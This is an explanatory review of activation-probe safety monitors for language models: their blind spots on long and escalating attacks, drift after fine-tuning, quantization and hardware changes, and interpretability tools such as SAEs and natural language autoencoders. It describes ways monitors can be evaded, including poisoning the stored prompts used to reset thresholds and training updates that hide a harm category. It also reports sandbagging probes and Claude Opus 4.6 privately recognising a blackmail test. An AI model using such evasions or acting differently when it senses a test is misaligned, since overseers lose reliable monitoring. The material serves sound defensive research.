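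Whether probes beat language models is less clear. The researchers write that one variant of the rolling-window probe outperforms every language model they tested, but that variant's error was 2.50%, higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's 2.04%. The ranking also depends on how heavily missed attacks are weighted. An earlier version of the study gave them a weight of 1 instead of 5, and the selected probe's error was then 0.88%, lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.94% and Flash's 1.32%. Under that weighting, the ordinary attention probe matched Pro at 0.94% while missing 92% of long attacks, so a monitor can have a low weighted error and still miss most attacks of one kind. The researchers later raised the weight because the chosen thresholds were letting too many attacks through.

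They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The search independently produced designs that take a maximum. Its best design had an error of 2.53%, statistically indistinguishable from the selected probe's, although the search had used feedback from some long prompts.

### Conversations and uncertain cases

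Attacks that began innocently and escalated over several turns were harder to detect than attacks in long prompts, and training on long prompts didn't help. The selected probe missed about a quarter of these escalating attacks and flagged 11.48% of harmless security conversations written to resemble them. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many of the attacks but flagged 19.67% of the harmless conversations. A linear probe with the exponential moving average described earlier missed only 5.41% of the attacks but flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations.

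One likely reason is that the training data contained only 41 such attacks. Another may be the probe's ten-token window, which works for a request buried in code because all the harm is in one place. An escalating conversation may not contain any short stretch that looks especially bad, so the probe depends on the model's later activations carrying information from earlier turns.

Attackers who adapt their requests to the defence still succeed against every method in the study, language models included.

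Deferring uncertain cases to a language model helped more than any further change to the probe. In this cascade, the system accepts the probe's verdict of "harmless" if its score is below a lower threshold and "harmful" if it is above an upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the cases in between. In the paper's main comparison, deferring 8% of cases gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though an appendix gives the share for the same setting as about 3%. The researchers estimate that the cascade costs roughly a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. The confidence intervals overlap, so the evidence for the saving is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

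The probe's design still matters in a cascade. If the diluted attack's score of −0.94 fell below the lower threshold, the cascade would not pass the attack to the language model.

### Other ways to combine token scores

Taking a maximum has a drawback even on inputs of moderate length. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) studied conversations about biological and chemical weapons, where harmless scientific discussion is full of alarming words, in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. They argue that both the maximum and the weighted loss in Anthropic's probe make a monitor more likely to react to a few such words. Adding more harmless examples to the training data had not solved the problem.

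Their alternative averages the logits over 16-token windows, as Anthropic's probe does, and then trains on the mean of the eight highest windows, so an exchange needs several suspicious windows to get a high score. For harmless exchanges only, they add a penalty when the scores of suspicious-looking windows vary a lot, which discourages isolated spikes. They found that the same penalty suppressed real evidence in harmful exchanges, since a harmful request and its answer can be far apart. Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so eight high windows can still come from one short passage, and the method requires less independent evidence than it may seem to.

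At a false positive rate of 1%, the method caught about 36% more harmful exchanges than strong earlier probes did. The AUROC rose much less, from 0.974 to about 0.982. The benefit was smaller on a more general set of high-stakes conversations. On a version of AUROC that emphasises low false positive rates, the method beat Anthropic's by about a point or less and trailed the best alternative by up to 1.4 points. These conversations averaged about 300 tokens, against 3,000 for the weapons data, and their definition of "high stakes" was looser. He and colleagues suspect that both differences contributed to the smaller benefit.

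Alfano and colleagues trained on long conversations, which takes more resources. Half of the conversations were over 18,000 tokens and some were over 200,000. Their probe keeps a running memory of 128 numbers and updates it at every token, instead of averaging over the conversation or taking a maximum. They compared it with an attention probe similar to the ordinary one in Google's study, but not with the rolling-window version. They measured AUROC at false positive rates below 10%, rescaled so that guessing gives 0.5. Their probe was much better at locating the harmful part of a conversation (0.884 against 0.786), but only slightly better at deciding whether a conversation contained any harm (0.950 against 0.930).

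Detection still declined as the preceding conversation grew longer, both for the probes and for the language models that Alfano and colleagues tested alongside them. They caution that long and short conversations also differed in content, and only 29 conversations had more than 128,000 tokens before the passage in question.

The probe's detection rate also depended on the source of the data. With the threshold set to flag at most 1% of harmless validation conversations, the probe detected 92.1% of harmful conversations from the synthetic campaign but only 72.7% of those from deployment data. With the threshold loosened to 5%, it detected 97.8% and 92.5%. Both kinds of data were in the training set, so the gap reflects a difference in difficulty more than a failure to generalise. A developer who tests only on synthetic attacks will still overestimate how well the probe works in deployment.

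They also tested the reverse of Google's shift, from long conversations to short isolated requests. At the 5% setting, the probe caught 94.7% of the harmful requests in their long test conversations, but 78.7% on a set of 1,000 standalone requests about known attack techniques. Language models did worse than the probe on the long conversations but better on the standalone requests at low false positive rates. So a probe can lose accuracy when inputs get shorter as well as when they get longer.

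### When a probe learns the wrong direction

Dilution can't explain every failure. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a linear probe to detect deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using only examples from role-playing scenarios. On new datasets of two insider-trading scenarios, the probe's AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706. On a new dataset for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, it was 0.606, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

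Yoo and Skapars found the 100 directions along which the role-playing activations varied most, known as principal components, and trained new probes on the other datasets using only those directions. These probes reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.95, so the directions did contain the information needed to classify the other datasets. The original probe could have used the same information, but its training gave weight to directions that worked only for role-play.

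They next tested whether a probe could do better with different components while still learning its weights from role-play alone. They added components one at a time, using labelled examples from the new dataset to decide which to keep. With 8 to 15 components on average, the probe's AUROC rose by 0.22 on the harder insider-trading dataset and by 0.23 on sandbagging. Choosing the components that the original probe relied on most did not help, nor did choosing the ones that best separated the new data.

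A developer who doesn't know what the next shift will be can't select components this way. Yoo and Skapars therefore gave a language model the role-playing examples at the two extremes of each component. The model described how the two groups differed and rated how likely that difference was to apply elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that got the top rating in two separate runs. This selection used no data from the new settings, and it raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on insider trading but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. The results are encouraging, but they come from one small model and one training set, so the method can't be relied on yet. They suggest that knowing what a direction represents can help a probe generalise.

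### Do SAE features transfer better than plain probes?

Many researchers had hoped that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would help monitors work on inputs unlike their training data. A plain probe can use every number in the activation, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training texts. If an SAE splits the activation into meaningful components, a probe restricted to a few of them should have less opportunity to pick up such differences. In k-sparse probing, researchers choose $k$ components and train a classifier on their strengths alone.

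Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested the idea and reported in 2025 that it had failed. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognise harmful intent in user prompts. To make the test hard, they added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts and turned others into harmless tasks, such as counting the words in a harmful sentence. The test set used different source datasets, jailbreaks and harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

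The plain linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new data. The best single sparse autoencoder (SAE) component could not fit the training set. A probe using about 20 components fitted the training set and did well on similar test data, but it did distinctly worse on the new data, where the team had expected it to have an advantage. Further training of the SAE on chat conversations closed about half the gap.

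One check by Smith and colleagues helps explain this. They trained plain probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation rather than the activation itself. This lowered the AUROC by only 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on the new data, so the SAE was losing information that mattered mainly on the new data. They also list other possible explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may represent accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones, in which case making a probe sparse would not favor the meaningful ones.

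The 0.999 doesn't contradict the result for the mean probe that missed 99% of long attacks on Gemini, because the two tests changed different things. Smith and colleagues varied the disguise and source of fairly short prompts, and their probes generally took the highest score in the prompt, so the rest of the text did little to dilute it. We can't infer much from either figure about how linear probes in general respond to new inputs.

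In a broader test with similar results, Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with standard classifiers on 113 datasets (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025). They included conditions where they thought SAEs had the best chance, such as few training examples, wrong labels and shifted test data. On average, logistic regression on the raw activations did better in every condition. SAE probes did win on some datasets, which would be useful if they captured something other methods missed. But the researchers could not build a combination of SAE probes and standard classifiers that consistently beat a combination of standard classifiers alone.

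Both teams found SAEs useful for inspecting data. Smith and colleagues found that one of the SAE components that best separated their harmful and harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. They cleaned the data before the main comparison, so the winning linear probe had also benefited from the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues had already shown that simpler methods could also find such flaws.

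Some results favour SAEs. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that detect personal information in the traffic of Rakuten's AI agents. SAE probes trained on synthetic examples worked much better on real data than other probes did. This evidence comes from the company that built the system, but the result is plausible and may be due to the task. In the 113-dataset comparison, SAEs did best on simple concepts for which they had one highly relevant component, and names and phone numbers are closer to such concepts than harmful intent is.

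Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, also recommend SAE-based probes over raw activation probes when little compute is available at inference time. With more compute, they prefer to ask the model a question about the text and probe the resulting activations, a method that generalised well and needed less training data. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested whether features for recognising answerable questions carried over between datasets, and found that neither SAE features nor plain probes were clearly better.

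SAEs have improved since 2025, but the newer ones have not changed the result of the comparison. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that outperforms earlier SAEs at sparse probing on SAEBench, the field's standard set of tests, but improves only marginally on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. Progress is also hard to measure. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined the measures in SAEBench and found that a version of sparse probing was the most reliable, but even it did not consistently distinguish variants of the same SAE design. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs with some parts frozen at random values did about as well on sparse probing as fully trained ones, so a good score on that test is weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses.

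The most direct reply to the negative results is *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), which argues that they are not a good reason to fall back on plain probes. It considers inputs that combine familiar concepts in unfamiliar ways. Suppose that, in a model with only two numbers per activation, flattery adds (1, 0), medical content adds (0, 1) and sarcasm adds (1, 1). A probe trained on texts that each contain one concept can separate flattery from the other two. But flattering medical text lands on (1, 1), the same point as sarcasm, so the probe misses it. Real activations have thousands of numbers, so exact collisions should be rare. But when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, a straight boundary can fail on the activations even where one would work on the concepts themselves.

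In the paper's experiments, linear probes failed on such combinations and SAEs failed to recover the underlying concepts, but sparse coding succeeded. An SAE estimates the strengths of its components in a single step, using the same learned calculation for every input. Sparse coding instead runs a new search for each activation to find the few components that best explain it. A live monitor would have to repeat that search for every token it reads, which would give up some of the computational savings that made probes attractive.

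## Does a monitor still work after the model is updated?

All these tests changed the inputs and kept the model fixed. But companies also fine-tune their models, compress them to save memory and move them to different hardware. Unless someone retrains the probe after such a change, it reads activations unlike those it was trained on.

### Why a probe fits one set of weights

Suppose each of a model's activations consists of two numbers. Activations average (3, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones, and a probe reads only the first number. If an engineer swaps the two numbers throughout the model and rearranges every layer's weights to match, the model's output stays the same. But harmful requests now average (1, 3), so the probe scores them the same as harmless ones. Ordinary training does not penalize such changes, because it depends only on the model's output.

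Models can be updated in several ways. Fine-tuning continues training on new examples. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that uses less memory, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction, which engineers can apply while the model runs or merge into the weights. Quantization stores each number in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16, and the goal is to keep the model's behaviour the same. QLoRA trains a LoRA correction on top of a quantized model.

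After fine-tuning, a new probe can usually still find the information. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained probes to recognise true statements in several versions of the open model OLMo-3. Probes trained on the post-trained versions made fewer errors than probes trained on the base model, whatever the number of labels. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) similarly found that probe accuracy on a recall task in OLMo-2-7B rose from 79% to 95% at the first stage of post-training and then levelled off. So when an old probe fails, it is most likely because the model now represents the information differently.

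Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, in *Feature Drift*, propose that a base model's SAE features remain relevant after fine-tuning but fire differently. If so, an SAE could still reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations well even when a monitor built on its features needs a new threshold.

### Which updates do the most damage

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, updated the models in twelve ways, and tested the old probes on the updated models. Five of the updates were forms of quantization, three were LoRA corrections trained for general instructions, safety or removing personal information, three were merged versions of those corrections, and one was QLoRA. Duan completed 2,520 tests across four monitors, six layers and five training samples for each probe. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05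 as a big drop, and an AUROC below 0.70 as a monitor no longer worth using.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Tests with a big drop | Tests ending below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Merging made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the new weights rather than from how engineers serve them. Quantization alone did almost no damage, but QLoRA did the most.

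The monitor for personal information degraded most, with big drops in 57% of tests. The monitor for harmful prompts had big drops in 36%, the one for a synthetic set of high-stakes situations in 21%, and the one for telling unsafe prompts from safe ones that only sound unsafe in 8%. The personal-information monitor also had the lowest starting AUROC, about 0.85, and two of the seven fine-tuning conditions directly retrained how the model handles personal information. Duan suggests that such a narrow concept may also lie along directions that fine-tuning easily displaces.

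This ranking may not carry over to other updates. The most stable monitor used a dataset called XSTest. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on a few hundred examples of refusals, and ordinary probes for XSTest lost 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC on average. The training data and one of the models differed from those used for the ranking, so a monitor that still works after one fine-tune may well fail after another.

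In Duan's repair, called label-free realignment, a developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix $A$ that maps each new activation $h'$ to something close to the old one. The developer then applies the old probe to $Ah'$ instead of $h'$. In the two-number example, $A$ would swap the numbers back. The method requires activations from the old model but no labels.

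Of 216 cases in the repair test, 111 had deteriorated enough to need repair. Realignment fixed all of them by a lenient standard, which required recovering only half of the lost AUROC, but the actual recovery was much better. Monitors for personal information returned to an AUROC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. When Duan shuffled the pairs of activations before fitting the matrix, the probe got worse, so the repair depends on pairing activations from the same prompt.

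### A threshold can fail while the ranking survives

Duan judged monitors mainly by AUROC, but a deployed monitor also needs a threshold. Suppose harmless prompts have scores that follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A threshold $T$ then flags this share of them:

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{T - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

If a monitor's scores on harmless prompts are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of those prompts. If an update raises every score by 1, the same threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above the new mean and flags 9.2%, so false alarms per million harmless prompts rise from 10,000 to 92,000. AUROC stays the same, as in the earlier flattery example, because every score shifts by the same amount.

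In a cascade, the same shift would send more traffic to the second stage. If the scores were normally distributed, a first threshold that escalates 5.5% of traffic, as Anthropic's does, would escalate about 27% after the shift.

A fall in scores is harder to notice. Suppose harmful prompts have scores with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, so the threshold of 2.33 catches 75% of them. If an update lowers every score by 1, the monitor catches only 37% of harmful prompts, but the false alarm rate falls to 0.04% and the AUROC stays at 0.98.

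Updates to real models can make a monitor flag too many prompts or too few. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and checked them after 16 public updates, in 18 tests. The false positive rate rose most when Mistral-7B went from its base version to its instruction-tuned one, from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.006. The monitor also caught 79% of harmful prompts, up from 40%, so it had become far too sensitive but could still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones almost as well as before. Updating the instruction-tuned model to its next version had the opposite effect, and detection fell from 74% to 37% while AUROC went from 0.978 to 0.973. By Duan's criteria, the monitor would not have counted as stale in any of the 18 tests.

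The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine tests in the first group, which mostly compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. In the second group, mostly later releases and post-training steps, it doubled in two of nine and fell by more than half in one. Updates to a model that has already had post-training may therefore raise the false positive rate less. But the first group used plain text for every model, while the second used each chat model's own format, which may also explain some of the difference.

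Changes in the mean and spread of harmless scores explained most of the damage. Shire and Kim could use both to reproduce the change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 tests in the second group, compared with 73% using the mean alone. Spread matters because the threshold is in the tail of the harmless scores. In the worked example, raising the standard deviation from 1 to 1.5 without moving the mean raises the false positive rate from 1% to 6%.

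Safety training seems especially disruptive to probes. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 steps on general instructions and, separately, on a safety dataset. At the worst layer, the false positive rate rose to 1.6 times its target after the general training and to 21 times after the safety training. They think safety training moves harmless prompts towards the probe's harmful side, though they haven't shown that this is the cause. Longer training did not make the damage worse.

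### Catching and repairing a shifted threshold

Shire and Kim compared ways of detecting damaged monitors on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first group. They counted a monitor as damaged if its false positive rate had at least doubled or had fallen by at least half.

| Check after the update | Damaged monitors it flags | Undamaged monitors it clears |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUROC, by Duan's criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
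| False positive rate estimated from mean and spread | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored harmless prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for any change in harmless scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Average thresholded confidence, a label-free accuracy estimate | 47.9% | over 89.8% |

The estimate in the second row uses the normal-distribution formula above. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raises too many alarms because it reacts to changes anywhere in the distribution, including far below the threshold. Even the direct count is sometimes wrong, mainly because it uses so few prompts. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a true rate of 1%, a developer expects ten alarms, but chance could easily produce from 4 to 17.

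To repair the monitor, the developer only has to score the stored harmless prompts with the updated model and pick a new threshold that flags 1% of them. In the first group, this brought the average false positive rate to between 0.98% and 1.02%. The new threshold doesn't guarantee the old detection rate. After the worst Mistral update, for example, the monitor with its new threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts, down from 40% before the update.

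The stored prompts also become a target for attackers. If the new threshold may flag only ten of 1,000 stored prompts, an attacker can slip in ten high-scoring harmful prompts that take up all ten flags, which raises the threshold above the score of every harmless prompt. In Shire and Kim's tests, monitors repaired with such a poisoned set flagged less than 2% of harmful prompts.

Realigning a monitor doesn't replace resetting its threshold, and a developer still has to measure the false positive rate afterwards. Duan doesn't specify how to fit the matrix, so Shire and Kim tried two methods. With ridge regression, the false positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 of their tests. With a method that allows only rotations and reflections, it did so in 13 of 27. Realignment preserved AUROC throughout, but the model update had barely changed it anyway.

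### The same weights on different hardware

Activations can change even when the weights don't. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. On a graphics processor, the order depends partly on how many requests are processed together, so the same prompt can produce slightly different activations at busy and quiet times.

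*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested 768 probes on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, using different batch sizes and three number formats. When the probes read the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed between set-ups. With the most precise format, 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size changed no verdicts in 201,960 comparisons. In Shire and Kim's hardware check, moving the same Mistral weights to a newer type of graphics processor also had little effect, changing the false positive rate by at most 0.3% of its value.

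Probes that read the model's own writing changed their verdicts more often. By the twentieth generated token, 2.8% of verdicts differed. The rate was 0.15% where the two runs had written the same tokens at every point Khatri checked, and 12.9% where they had not. Rounding can change which of two nearly tied words the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text. With the common 16-bit format bfloat16, changing the batch size caused a quarter of the responses to diverge by the twentieth token. Most of the changed verdicts therefore come from the probe judging a different text, rather than from misreading the same one.

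Most of this did not show up in accuracy, which moved by only about 0.3 percentage points at the twentieth token because changes in one direction cancelled changes in the other. AUROC moved even less. Khatri's probes detected film-review sentiment and spam, which are easier to classify than disguised harmful requests, and the batches held at most 16 texts. A safety monitor with a strict threshold on a busy server could be affected more.

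One set-up failed completely because Gemma-3-4B's activations exceeded 65,504, the largest number the float16 format can hold, and turned into "not a number" at every layer tested except the earliest. Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, "not a number" is never greater than a threshold, so a monitor that doesn't check for invalid values would raise no alert.

### Moving a monitor to a different model

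Replacing the model altogether is a bigger change than any of these. The new model may have more layers or longer activations, so an old probe might not even fit. Bakker and Louizos, who work at Qualcomm, describe each text by its distance from a fixed set of reference texts, or anchors. Both models read the same $k$ anchors, $a_1$ to $a_k$, and the probe receives

$$R(x) = \big(\theta(g(x), g(a_1)), \dots, \theta(g(x), g(a_k))\big)$$

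where $g(x)$ joins the activations from all the layers into one long vector and $\theta$ is the angle between two vectors. The probe always receives $k$ numbers, usually 300 or 600, whatever the size of the model. It also doesn't matter if the model's numbers are in a different order. An activation of (3, 1) makes an angle of 18.4° with an anchor at (2, 0), and after the swap, (1, 3) makes the same angle with (0, 2).

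A developer can train a probe on one model and use it on another without any new labels, after running the anchors through the new model once. Bakker and Louizos had several source models and chose the probe that transferred best. In detecting unsafe responses to prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, a transferred probe had an average AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.949 for an anchored probe trained on the target model. Since guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, the transferred probe kept 81% of the improvement over chance (0.364 out of 0.449). Averaged within each kind of task, transferred probes kept between 85% and 99% of this improvement. On trivia questions, ordinary probes did no better than chance when moved between Llama and Mistral models with activations of the same length.

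Some probes also worked when both the model and the data changed. A probe trained to predict whether one model would solve a set of competition problems had an AUROC of 0.705 when used on another model solving school-level word problems. An ordinary probe used on the model it was trained on had an AUROC of 0.630 on the same word problems.

The failures are hard to predict, and a developer can't tell from the success of a trivia probe whether a safety probe will also transfer. On the competition problems, transferred probes had an AUROC of only 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B. A probe trained on that model reached 0.787, so the information was present in a form the old probes couldn't use. Transferred probes were also near chance at identifying true answers in Llama-3.2-3B on the TruthfulQA dataset, where that model answers poorly. On BeaverTails, AUROC fell to 0.630 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.575 for GPT-OSS-20B,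 but these newer models gave so few unsafe responses that both figures are very uncertain.

Anchors can help with ordinary updates too. After refusal training, anchored probes on Qwen2.5-7B lost at most 0.012 of AUROC on average, while ordinary probes lost 0.048 to 0.081. On the 3-billion-parameter version, anchored probes lost 0.033 to 0.042 and ordinary probes lost 0.080 to 0.098. The angles may not be the main reason, because the anchored probes in this test combined six layers while the ordinary ones read one layer each. On the larger model, anchored probes that read a single layer usually did worse than ordinary probes. Running the anchors through the updated model again, which should help if the whole space had rotated, did not reliably improve the six-layer probes.

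Anchors don't determine the monitor's threshold either. Bakker and Louizos report AUROC and the detection rate at a 10% false positive rate measured on the new model, so anyone who moves a monitor still needs to run harmless prompts through the new model to set the threshold.

### What to check after each update

Before the update, the developer needs to save the text of the harmless prompts as well as their scores, a set of labelled harmful prompts for each kind of harm, and the old model's activations in case the monitor needs realigning. Anyone who could benefit from changing the prompt sets should not have access to them. The sets also have to be large enough to set the threshold reliably. At a 1% false positive rate, a thousand harmless prompts give about ten false alarms, but at a 0.05% rate it takes 20,000 prompts to get as many.

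Once the new model is running in the number format and on the hardware that users will get, the developer should first check for invalid activations. The developer can then count how many stored harmless prompts score above the old threshold and how many harmful ones the monitor still catches. The harmful prompts need a separate count for each category. Shire and Kim trained updates to hide one category from the monitor. For one of the three categories they targeted, three of five attempts succeeded without triggering either the AUROC check or the check on the estimated false positive rate. Testing the monitor on labelled harmful prompts from each category revealed the loss every time, but Shire and Kim did not test an attacker who knew which prompts were in the test set.

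If the false positive rate has changed but AUROC has not fallen, a new threshold is enough. If AUROC has fallen, the developer can try realignment first and retrain with labels if that fails. Either way, the developer then has to set the threshold again on prompts that weren't used for the realignment or retraining.

Monitors that read responses need two tests. The first runs saved conversations through both the old and new models. The text is the same for both, so any difference in the monitor's results comes from the activations. The second runs the monitor on fresh responses from the new model, since those are what it will read in use. In a small comparison of 12 cases, Duan found a larger drop for probes on responses (0.082) than for probes on prompts (0.030).

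A company with hundreds of monitors could test the most vulnerable first. Duan trained a predictor to identify them from facts available before the update, such as the layer, the type of update and the probe's original accuracy. When only 30% of the monitors could be rechecked, the predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops in accuracy than simpler methods did. Its advantage was small on a model that was not in its training data, and Duan recommends using it only to decide the order of the tests.

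## Can features show what a model knows but does not say?

Developers can check the labels for a misuse monitor by reading the conversation, because a request for a nerve agent recipe is harmful however the model interprets it. Monitoring the model's own conduct is harder, because the same words can be honest from one model and a lie from another. If a model denies having a hidden goal, for example, developers can't tell from the transcript alone whether the denial is true. Reliable labels are therefore scarce, so researchers have either looked for methods that need no labels or tried to create situations in which they know the model is lying.

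### Turning an activation into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models. The first turns an activation into a written explanation, and the second turns that explanation back into an activation. Both start as copies of the model being studied, whose own weights stay fixed. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

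The first half, the verbalizer, takes a standard prompt with instructions to describe a vector. The prompt contains a placeholder, and the software replaces the placeholder's usual vector with the activation. The verbalizer then writes four or five snippets of text. The second half, the reconstructor, receives only those snippets and outputs an estimate of the original activation.

Training minimises the average squared distance between the two:

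$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\| h - \hat h(z) \|^2$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the explanation, and $\hat h(z)$ is the reconstruction of $h$ from $z$. The reconstructor is trained by regression to predict $h$. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to a smaller reconstruction error.

Untrained copies of the model wrote nonsense when given an activation this way. The researchers therefore began by cutting texts off at random points and asking Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions.

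The reconstruction score is the share of variance explained. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means it is perfect. If guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. After the first stage of training, the NLAs typically scored 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8.

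NLAs don't require anyone to name a concept in advance, as a probe does, or to work out what a component means, as an SAE does. But the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. NLAs are therefore practical for auditing selected transcripts but not for monitoring live traffic.

### Why a fluent explanation can be wrong

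Reconstruction tests whether the text contains enough information to recover the activation, not whether the text is true. For a passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty, if swapping one king's name for another in the verbalizer's text barely changes the reconstructed activation, training barely penalises the verbalizer for naming the wrong king. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues more generally that a sentence can identify an activation while wrongly explaining what it does.

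Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many errors of this kind. One explanation of a passage on Korean historical records cited a chronicle that does not appear in the passage. Explanations were more often right about themes than about details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

Another risk is that the two halves develop a private code, in which a false phrase carries information that only the reconstructor can use. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that NLA pairs consistently did this in an artificial setting where the researchers knew which statements were true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes in their NLAs by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their order and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. But these tests would miss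 a code made of false claims, because the claims keep their meaning when they are paraphrased, reordered or translated.

The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Readers can check its claims about the input against the text, but they can't check its claims about the model's reasoning this way. The researchers therefore put more trust in themes, and in claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, which were more often true when they could be checked.

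Changes to the training can reduce the errors. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) used a judge model to reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones. Doing this for a short final phase of training made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, but doing it throughout made the explanations vague. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trained the second half to model the whole range of activations that fit an explanation, instead of guessing one. This curbed the growth of false claims in three families of models. Neither change directly tests an explanation's claims about the model's reasoning.

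There is still good evidence that NLAs can recover knowledge that a model doesn't report. Bazzani and Mossing asked the small open model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's author. Qwen was more accurate when reading NLA explanations of its own activations than when reading the text itself, for almost every phrasing of the question. The NLAs were less useful for working out why the model had made a mistake. On a test of whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, scores stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps. Scores on some other tests fell with further training even as reconstruction improved.

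### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic investigated whether the model could tell when it was being tested. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. In one test, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to retire it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle and did not mention a test in its written reasoning, but the NLA explanations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

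In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this across many transcripts. They sampled 50 random tokens from Opus's responses in each transcript and generated an explanation for each token. A grading model then checked the explanations for signs that Opus recognised a test, and one positive explanation was enough to flag the transcript. The method flagged 16% of transcripts in a test of destructive actions while coding, although Opus never mentioned being tested in any of them. It flagged 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, and under 1% of ordinary conversations. The flagged share exceeded 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten Opus never voiced any suspicion.

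These percentages depend heavily on the rule that one explanation in 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If one explanation in 200 were a false alarm, independently of the others, the rule would flag 22% of transcripts by chance. The low rate on ordinary conversations shows that false alarms are much rarer there, but benchmark problems look more like tests and might cause more of them. The researchers advise using the figures only to compare conditions.

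Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected when they made the situation more or less like a test. Besides comparing evaluations with real use, they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. The flagged share fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. In six evaluations, they also added a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations, which raised the flagged share in all six. Subtracting the direction lowered the share.

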